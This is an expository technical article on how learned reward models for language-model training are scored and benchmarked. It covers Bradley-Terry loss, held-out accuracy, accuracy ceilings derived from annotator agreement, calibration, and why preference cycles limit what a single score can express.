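# Held-out preference accuracy as a test of learned reward models, and what it says about their expressiveness

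## Reward models and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model is a learned function that scores another system's outputs, standing in for human judgement during that system's training. For example, given a question and a language model's answer, it returns one number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Developers use reward models because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. The system being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every output it might produce, and training shifts probability towards outputs with high scores. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of comparisons kept out of its training data for which it correctly predicts the preferred output.

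Some tasks need no reward model because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against its tests. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that general-purpose training has no such check, and it still depends on learned scores.

Every reward model has an intended objective, which is what the designers want the policy to achieve, whether or not any score can express it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early and influential OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted short summaries of Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one with fewer than 48 tokens (word pieces) that conveyed the post faithfully to someone who could read only the summary. A score that measured this exactly, for every post and every possible summary, would be the true reward. Nobody has such a score, so experiments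 that need one use a stand-in, often a second reward model whose scores are treated as correct by definition.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn mostly from comparisons between outputs. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the post author's own summary. Hired labelers then picked the better summary in each pair. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that its researchers did not, so the team trained its labelers closely and kept checking their work. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

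Later datasets are much larger and rely less on people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million pairs. People verified a small part of these, and language models, guided by the human labels, verified most of the rest.

Each record has a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$. To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It makes the chance of preferring one output a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

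$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a deficit of 1 point gives 0.27. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the training comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It is small when the chosen output leads by a wide margin and grows steadily as the rejected output pulls ahead. The function $r$ itself is normally a pretrained language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. A newer family, generative reward models, writes out an evaluation in words before giving a verdict.

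*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every output has a fixed value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias for each output added, and picks the output that looks better. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice of a randomly drawn annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the difference is Gaussian, the choice follows the older, related Thurstone model.

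Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than sport does. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, an output is typically compared with only one other output, once, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each output. The method works because the score is a function of the text, so what the model learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. The model can therefore also score outputs that no annotator has compared, which a held-out test requires.

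The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

### How the scores steer a policy

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In policy-gradient training, the policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of outputs that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. In its basic form, each step moves the policy's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

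$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of producing $y$ and $b(x)$ is the reward it can expect on that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a variant that restrains the size of each update.

The reward $R$ in this expression is usually not the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

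$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to produce some summary as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so that summary loses 0.3 from its score. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

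Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ outputs from the policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's parameters. Only the order of the scores affects which output it keeps. Sun and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model used to pick out good outputs needs to match the true reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. Policy-gradient training requires more of the reward model, because the size of each update depends on the size of the score differences.

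### Held-out accuracy

Take a set $D$ of comparisons that played no part in training. Held-out accuracy is the share on which the reward model scores the chosen output higher:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Five invented comparisons show the calculation.

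| Comparison | Score of chosen output | Score of rejected output | Difference | Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.52 | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
| 4 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | yes |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |

Four of the five comparisons are correct, so the accuracy is 80%. The second, with a margin of 0.1, counts as much as the fourth, with a margin of 3. If every score were ten times as large, the accuracy would still be 80%, but the average Bradley–Terry loss would rise from 0.52 to 2.06, and nearly all of that loss would come from the one confident mistake. Accuracy therefore depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, while training also uses the size of the margin.

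The precision of measured accuracy also depends on sample size. With five comparisons, a single reversed result changes the measured accuracy by 20 points. With 2,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about one point, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

The simplest version of the test sets aside part of the project's own data. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of their Reddit posts, and found that validation accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the training data and by about 1.8 points with each doubling of the model's size. This kind of split treats the annotator's choice as the correct answer, so its labels include annotator noise. It also covers only the kinds of output already in the dataset. In an October 2026 experiment on story writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative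 Reward Models* (2026) used one reward model to stand in for the true reward, and reported that this model matched 79% of held-out labels derived from readers' votes. The paper adds that this shows agreement on the original pairs of stories, but not on what a policy writes after optimisation.

### The public test sets

A private split cannot be used to compare reward models from different developers, so public test sets filled that gap. The first to become a standard was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and a reward model is correct on a pair when it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Each pair was meant to have a subtle but checkable reason for the right answer, such as a bug in one of two programs or a false statement in one of two replies. *RewardBench* is now mainly of historical interest as a measure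 of progress. By March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) described performance on it as close to saturation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also notes that the developers of one widely downloaded reward model had to drop 4,957 training pairs for its second release because they overlapped with the benchmark.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger author. For chat, they planted factual errors in the rejected answers and had human annotators confirm them. For code and mathematics, they relied on unit tests and known solutions. They produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. "Easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy those in which the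 styles match, and "hard" accuracy those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66. In 2024 a leading reward model reached only 46.6% on hard comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. Ordinary reward models still do this badly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a popular public dataset and measured 87.6% accuracy on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones.

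*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a two-part test set for reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people. Accuracy on this part excludes ties and counts the response the voter preferred as correct. The correctness part takes questions from five benchmarks with checkable answers, samples 32 responses to each, and pairs correct responses with incorrect ones from the same language model. The errors are therefore ones the model made without being asked to.

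With 32 responses per question, researchers can also run best-of-n selection directly. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) did this for 14 scorers, including a simple length rule, on all five benchmarks. In 30 of the 70 combinations, the scorer did worse than always picking the same sample number, such as the 17th. That number was the best one in hindsight, which gives the fixed choice an advantage, but sample numbers carry no information about quality.

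*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four answers per prompt instead of two in most of the test. Only one is correct, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The reward model must score the correct answer above all three others to get the prompt right. A model that made each of those comparisons correctly 95% of the time would, if its errors were independent, get about 86% of the prompts right, so scores in this format run lower than pairwise ones for the same quality of judgement. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased queries from real users.

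Its six domains use different methods to determine the correct answer. For factuality, two language models had to agree independently on whether an answer was accurate. For precise instruction following, a program checks a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. Mathematics combines majority voting with manual checks, and safety combines written rubrics with human review. In the "focus" domain, the wrong answers are deliberately off topic because they respond to a slightly altered prompt. The "ties" domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Credit there depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether that gap is wider than the spread among the right answers. The final score is the plain average over the six domains.

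Two 8-billion-parameter models from Liu, Zeng and colleagues still have some of the strongest published results across these tests in 2026. One is their standard release, and the other is an experimental model whose training data also included discarded pairs with the labels reversed. The table compares them with *Skill-RM* (June 2026), a system in which a general language model follows a written evaluation procedure and can use tools.

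| Test set | What settles the correct answer | Chance | Skywork-Reward-V2, standard 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental 8B | Skill-RM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | designed contrast with a checkable reason | 50% | 96.4 | 97.8 | – |
| RM-Bench | planted or verified error, style varied | 50% | 92.8 | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| PPE, preference | human vote | 50% | 77.3 | 79.8 | – |
| PPE, correctness | verifiable answer | 50% | 83.4 | 87.2 | – |
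| RewardBench 2 | one correct answer among four, by domain-specific checks | 25% | 84.1 | 86.5 | 85.0 |

Skill-RM reached 86.0 on RewardBench 2 when given reference answers and similar aids for individual questions. These figures probably understate what the best current systems could do, since the closed models in the same comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Human votes remain the hardest of the two-way tests to predict, in part because voters disagree. RewardBench 2 is also not saturated, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which tracks 188 systems on the benchmark. The experimental model scores 99.2 on focus but only 67.8 on precise instruction following. Smaller generative models score well below the leaders. In November 2026, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) reported 87.2 on RewardBench and 75.7 on RM-Bench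 for the 8-billion-parameter version of its model.

### Why accuracy became the standard

Frick and colleagues write that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it leads to a good policy. They explain that hardly anyone runs this test for every candidate because it requires training and evaluating a new language model for each reward model, which they call "prohibitively expensive". Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy once. By contrast, testing a reward model on all of RewardBench requires scoring 5,970 outputs, with no training.

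Accuracy can also be measured without access to the true reward, using only a list of choices or known answers. The same list can be used to test every reward model, which makes leaderboards possible. Accuracy also fits the training procedure, because the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to score the chosen output higher. But these advantages don't guarantee that higher accuracy predicts a better policy, which has to be tested by experiment.

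### Prediction, representation and guidance

Held-out accuracy is direct evidence of whether a reward model predicts choices. A separate question is whether the model can represent the intended objective, meaning whether any setting of its parameters would express what the designers want. A third is whether the model guides a policy well once training starts pushing towards high scores.

In the summarisation project, the largest reward model in the main experiments predicted labelers' preferences nearly as well as a person did. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from its training comparisons, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Despite this accuracy, the experiments did not establish that the network could express the objective in full. A single score does look like a reasonable form for that objective, since a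 summary can convey a post more or less faithfully.

To test how well the reward model guided training, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, relaxing the drift penalty step by step. Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The researchers noted that the reward model had limited capacity and had learned from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. Only limited capacity would mean that the network could not represent the objective, because if the problem was the comparisons, the same network might have learned the objective from better data. Accuracy on ordinary summaries cannot show which explanation is right.

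## What an accuracy figure means when people disagree

A reward model that predicts 70% of human choices may be poor or nearly as good as possible, depending on how much people agree. If everyone prefers the same output in every pair, the model gets 30% of clear-cut cases wrong. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model that sees only the prompt and the two outputs can average better than 70%. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55% accuracy is strikingly good for predicting whether a stock will rise but extremely weak for predicting the motion of the Earth.

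### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer output A to output B, and the test set records the choice of one annotator drawn at random. A predictor that picks A is right with probability $p$, and one that picks B is right with probability $1-p$. The best possible predictor picks whichever output more people prefer, so it is right with probability

$$m = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

The accuracy ceiling $c$ is the average of $m$ over the test set. If annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling is 80%.

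Most datasets have one label per pair, which leaves $p$ unknown. But many projects give a sample of pairs to several people and report how often two of them agree. Call this agreement rate $q$. On a single pair, two annotators agree when both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, or equally $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Since $1-m$ is never larger than $m$,

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 \le m \cdot m + (1-m) \cdot m = m$$

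Averaging both sides over all pairs gives $q \le c$. The ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate.

An upper limit follows from writing the same quantity another way. Twice the agreement probability, minus one, equals $(2m-1)^2$. Averaged over pairs, this means that $2q-1$ is the mean of $(2m-1)^2$. The mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so $2q-1 \ge (2c-1)^2$. Rearranging gives the full range:

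$$q \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2q-1}}{2}$$

In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. With $q = 0.73$, the ceiling lies between 0.73 and about 0.84. It is 0.73 if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, and about 0.84 if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. Both situations produce the same agreement rate, so distinguishing them requires more votes per pair.

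A good classifier can match people's labels more often than two annotators agree with each other, because either annotator may hold the minority view, while the best predictor always predicts the majority view. Simulations by Richie and colleagues (2022), cited in Inoshita's *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), led to the same conclusion. This contradicts a common assumption, which *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis, that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

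The derivation assumes that annotators are interchangeable, so that each label is an independent draw from the same pool of people and the model has no information about who gave it. It also assumes that each test pair has one person's label, and that the pairs used to measure agreement resemble those in the test. A model given an annotator's past choices could exceed this ceiling. Careless clicks lower the ceiling just as real differences of taste do, so clearer instructions or better training for annotators might raise it. Inoshita therefore defines a ceiling relative to a particular group of annotators, their guidelines, the context they see and the labels available to them.

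### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues call the share of achievable improvement that a model delivers its completeness. They compare the model's error with that of a naive rule and with the lowest error that any rule could reach from the same inputs. For two-way comparisons, where guessing scores 50%, this becomes

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{\text{ceiling} - 0.5}$$

An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with an accuracy ceiling of either 73% or 84%. A model with 70% accuracy is 20 points above guessing, which is 87% of the possible improvement if the ceiling is 73% (20 of 23 points) but only 59% if it is 84% (20 of 34 points).

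The idea goes back to an experiment on how people imitate randomness. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Guessing gave a mean squared error of 0.250, and existing psychological theories reduced it to 0.249, a statistically significant gain that looked trivial. But the best achievable error was 0.243, so the theories had captured about 15% of the possible improvement over guessing.

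Kleinberg and colleagues could find that best error because seven flips have only 128 possible sequences. With nearly 22,000 sequences in their data, they recorded what usually followed each one. This does not work for reward models, because almost every pair of outputs is unique. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a fallback of using the error of another flexible learning algorithm as a proxy for the best achievable error. If that algorithm misses the same patterns as the reward model, the estimated accuracy ceiling will be too low and completeness too high.

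Completeness indicates where to look for improvement. Liang notes that a model far below the ceiling may be missing patterns in the information it already has, while a model near the ceiling needs new inputs. For a reward model, a new input could be information about the person whose choice it is predicting. Completeness also depends on the test set, so adding contested pairs can change it even if the model stays the same. It does not measure how many other patterns of choice the model could have fitted equally well, a separate property called restrictiveness.

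### How much annotators agree

On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with one another (66.5% against 66.9%). Labeler agreement of 66.9% implies that the best possible accuracy is between 67% and 79%, so the model achieved between 57% and 98% of the possible improvement over chance. A model that matches a typical person may therefore still be far from the best possible prediction.

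Datasets with several votes per pair should narrow the range, but small panels exaggerate agreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in several datasets. For a set of Reddit summaries with between seven and eight annotators per pair, the share was 84%, far above the 65% or so expected if annotators voted by coin toss. For HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers with an average of 3.5 annotators per pair, it was 74%. Coin tosses would give 75% with three annotators and 69% with four, so if the 74% is a plain share of votes, it is hardly evidence of agreement. The figure for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, is 63%. That is below what coin tosses would give, so it is probably not a plain share of votes.

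The same problem affects the dataset of graphic designs in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and similar work from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The five designers in each group all agreed on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36%, and split three to two on 47%.

Zhu and colleagues report a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula computes the majority's share of all five votes, so each designer's own vote helps form the majority. Five people voting at random would score 0.69. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting a tie as half, gives about 0.60. Two designers agree on about 58% of pairs, so by the inequality above, no model could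 correctly predict an individual designer's choice more than about 70% of the time.

The table applies the inequality to several sets of judgements. The last three rows convert average rank correlations from Zhu and colleagues into agreement rates.

| Judgements | Two judges agree | Ceiling for predicting one judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, researchers | 73% | 73–84% |
| News summaries, labelers | 67% | 67–79% |
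| Images from four strong generators | 65% | 65–77% |
| Graphic design, professional designers | 58% | 58–70% |
| Types of sushi | 57% | 57–69% |

A reward model could reach 70% accuracy on the sushi data only by luck, but the same accuracy on the Reddit summaries could leave a lot of room for improvement.

Developers still publish accuracy without any measure of agreement. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had trained on more than five million human comparisons. With ties excluded, it picked the human winner in 87.5% of mathematics comparisons, 73.9% of coding comparisons and 71.5% of comparisons on other specialist subjects. The model may understand mathematics better, or people may agree more about it, and these figures don't show which. They do show that people agree fairly often about mathematics. Apart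 from sampling error of about three points, the ceiling for mathematics must be at least 87.5%, which requires two voters to agree on at least 78% of pairs. The 71.5% accuracy on other specialist subjects doesn't establish similar agreement, and it could be close to the ceiling or well below it.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model should not beat the ceiling except by luck, so a score clearly above it means something is wrong with the comparison. The cause may be leakage, where test pairs are also in the training data. This happened with thousands of *RewardBench* pairs in the first release of one popular reward model. A model that has memorised an annotator's vote can predict it correctly even if the vote was nearly random.

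Accuracy can also seem too high for a harmless reason, which is that the test uses the majority's choice as the correct answer. Suppose every pair divides people 84 to 16. A model that always picks the more popular option will match one random annotator 84% of the time, but it will match the majority of a five-person panel about 97% of the time, because the panel's majority rarely differs from the population's. A score of 90% would be impossible against single annotators but mediocre against panel majorities. Reports of accuracy therefore need to state whether each label came from one person or a vote.

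Zhu and colleagues trained a small graphic-design model that agreed with the majority of five designers 61.1% of the time, while nine existing systems scored between 49.9% and 54.3%. They regard any score above 78% as suspect, very likely a sign of leakage or misaligned labels. But at this level of agreement among designers, a model that predicts the majority could reach about 83%, so a score of 80% would not prove that anything had gone wrong. The trained model has covered at least a third of the distance from chance (50%) to that higher limit. It was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed, which suggests that much of its error comes from the model and not from human disagreement.

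The estimate of the ceiling can also be wrong. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people each. With seven emotion categories, different statistical methods put the lowest achievable error between 25.8% and 39.1%, which puts the estimated accuracy ceiling between 61% and 74%. A classifier with 68% accuracy would be below the ceiling by one method and above it by another. Inoshita's procedure treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of leakage, an underestimated ceiling or a mismatch between the two tests, never as evidence of superhuman performance. Given these uncertainties, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of one representative classifier's errors were unavoidable.

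### Calibration and log loss

To reach the accuracy ceiling, a model only has to pick the output that more people prefer, even if its estimate of how many prefer it is badly wrong. If 60% of people prefer output A, a model that gives A a 51% chance of winning and one that gives it a 99% chance both pick A, and both are right 60% of the time.

Log loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss computed on held-out data, separates them. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

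| Predicted chance that A wins | Accuracy | Expected log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 60% | 0.689 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 99% | 60% | 1.848 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true share. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is also lowest there on average, but it penalizes confident mistakes less. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outputs it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time.

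Reward models can differ greatly in log loss at the same accuracy. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained two Bradley–Terry models on the same comparisons, each with ten votes generated by other models. The first model learned from the share of votes for each output, and the second from the majority's choice alone. On human votes from the PPE preference test, their accuracy was almost identical, at 59.2% and 59.5%, but their log losses were 0.729 and 1.251. Both losses are worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every output a 50% chance. A model with 59% accuracy that gave each of its picks a 59% chance would have scored about 0.68, so the two models' losses were worse than 0.693 because they were overconfident.

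This matters for policy-gradient training, which responds to the size of score differences. A 60% prediction corresponds to a score difference of 0.4, and a 99% prediction to a difference of 4.6. In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to steer a small language model, and used a stronger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. Reward models trained on majority labels and on vote shares did about equally well in best-of-$n$ selection, which depends only on the order of scores. Under PPO, the policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon deteriorated. Using vote shares did not always prevent this, because the policy trained with another type of reward model that used them also deteriorated.

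### Predicting the spread of opinion

Calibration is often easy to improve. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's score differences by one constant, chosen on held-out data, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence without changing which output it scores higher. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, applied it to a language model that judged pairs of answers. Agreement with the majority stayed at 80.74%, while the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency fell from 0.129 to 0.083. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also adjusted the probabilities of open reward models after training, which brought them closer to observed preferences.

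*Judging with Confidence* also trained judges to state the share of people who would prefer each answer. With a reward based on the Brier score, agreement with the majority rose to 87.06%, and the error in the predicted shares fell by about a third compared with the original model. This method, using 50,000 pairs with one vote each, did better than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. One vote per pair can be enough because a judge gets the best Brier score on average by stating the true share, even though a single vote doesn't reveal that share. But the comparison changed both the data and the training method, so it does not isolate the value of more pairs. All the votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, and real people may disagree in other ways.

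*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models should be trained on vote shares because lasting disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity, not error. But the practical gain over recalibration may be modest. In a November 2026 experiment on the severity of cyberbullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) cut log loss from 1.244 to 0.755 by training on the spread of labels instead of the majority label, but found that calibration could recover most of that spread.

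Recalibrating with a single constant makes the model less confident about every pair, so it cannot identify the pairs on which people really differ. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found this limit in labelled text. Either a few annotators per item or uniform smoothing could match the overall spread of opinion, but ranking items by how contested they were took many annotators, and no amount of smoothing could replace them.

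Some reward models represent disagreement directly. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express it only by moving two scores closer together, so a pair of equally good answers looks the same as a pair that divides people sharply. Fang and colleagues worked with a Gaussian reward model, which gives each output an average score $r$ and a spread $s$. The chance of preferring the first output is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

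where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot fix these numbers, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues solved this by also labelling each output as above or below two quality thresholds. On the test described above, this brought log loss down to between 0.680 and 0.696 and raised accuracy slightly, to about 61%.

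Halpern and colleagues train several reward models together and require the weighted share of models that prefer an output to match the share of people who do. If 70% of annotators prefer A, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. On held-out prompts, groups of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it cast one all-or-nothing vote per pair. This is a weak comparison because a single Bradley–Terry model can also output probabilities. But a group has the advantage that each member ranks outputs consistently and can train its own policy, so one of the policies can still reflect a minority view. Vote shares don't measure how strongly people feel, however, so a minority with intense preferences counts the same as an indifferent one.

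## What it means for a reward model to be expressive

Researchers use "expressiveness" to discuss three different limits. The first is the form of the reward model, which restricts what it could represent even with ideal parameters. An ordinary reward model gives each output one number, and some patterns of preference don't fit that form. The second is what a particular trained model has learned, which may be much less than its form allows because of its data or training. Either of these limits can keep a model below the accuracy ceiling. The third is the objective itself, since some objectives cannot be written as a score by any model.

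A reward model that scores summaries one at a time could express faithfulness, but if it is trained on careless labels, it may learn to reward length instead. Even with perfect data, no such model can express the goal that a summariser's mistakes shouldn't all favour the same political party, because that goal concerns the whole collection of summaries.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language, where the meaning of an expression is the preferences over behaviour it leads to. Two sets of rewards have the same meaning if they lead to the same preferences. The language's expressiveness then depends on which preferences it can express.

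### What a single score can represent

Any finite set of outputs ranked from best to worst without ties can be scored to match the ranking. The worst output gets a score of 1, the next worst gets 2, and so on. The higher-ranked output in every pair then has the higher score, so a model with these scores predicts every comparison correctly.

Real data consist of comparisons, which may not fit any single ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, a score can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. One score that works is the number of other outputs that each output beats. Without cycles, an output that beats B also beats everything B beats, so its count is at least one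 higher than B's.

Matching the probabilities of people's preferences is harder than matching their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then 69% must prefer A to C. If the real figure were 55% or 90%, a reward model could still rank the three outputs correctly, but no set of scores could match all three percentages.

Training to match the probabilities can even produce the wrong order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces each output's average win rate against the outputs in the training distribution. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C, and all three outputs are equally common in training. The majority's ranking is A, B, C, which scores of 3, 2 and 1 would reproduce. But A wins 51% of its comparisons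 with the other two outputs while B wins 74%, so the fitted model scores B highest and wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

If C made up only 1% of the training outputs, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the fitted model would put A first, though the people and the form of the model would be the same. So what a trained model learns depends on which outputs its developers sampled, even with unlimited data.

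### Cycles and the two-thirds bound

Suppose a test set contains three comparisons: A over B, B over C, and C over A. To get all three right, a reward model would need every score difference below to be positive:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0$$

The three differences always sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. They therefore cannot all be positive, so at least one comparison must be wrong. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 get the other two right, so the highest possible accuracy is two-thirds.

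Bradley–Terry training may not produce a model that gets even two of the three comparisons right. If the three are equally common in the training data, the average loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The model then gives every comparison a probability of 50%, and whether it gets one or two right depends on small accidents of training.

The bound extends to any set of comparisons. Draw an arrow from the preferred output to the rejected one in each comparison. Let $N$ be the number of arrows, and let $F$ be the smallest number that someone would have to reverse to remove every cycle. Then

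$$\text{highest accuracy of any score} = 1 - \frac{F}{N}$$

The comparisons that a score gets right all point from a higher score to a lower one, so they cannot form a cycle, and at least $F$ comparisons must be wrong. Some score gets only $F$ wrong, because reversing the right $F$ arrows leaves a set without cycles, which a score can reproduce in full. Computer scientists call these $F$ arrows a minimum feedback arc set. Finding one is NP-complete, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, so they use an approximation.

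If A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, reversing one of the six comparisons removes the cycle, so a score can reach 83% accuracy. If two cycles share a comparison, such as A over B, reversing it breaks both, so the number of reversals needed can be smaller than the number of cycles.

When the data cover every pair, looking for cycles of three is enough. Liu and colleagues show that any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Then A, C and D form a cycle if people prefer A to C, and A, B and C form one if they prefer C to A.

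### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

A group can have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, and three voters are enough to produce it.

| Choice | Voter 1 (ranks A, B, C) | Voter 2 (ranks B, C, A) | Voter 3 (ranks C, A, B) | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

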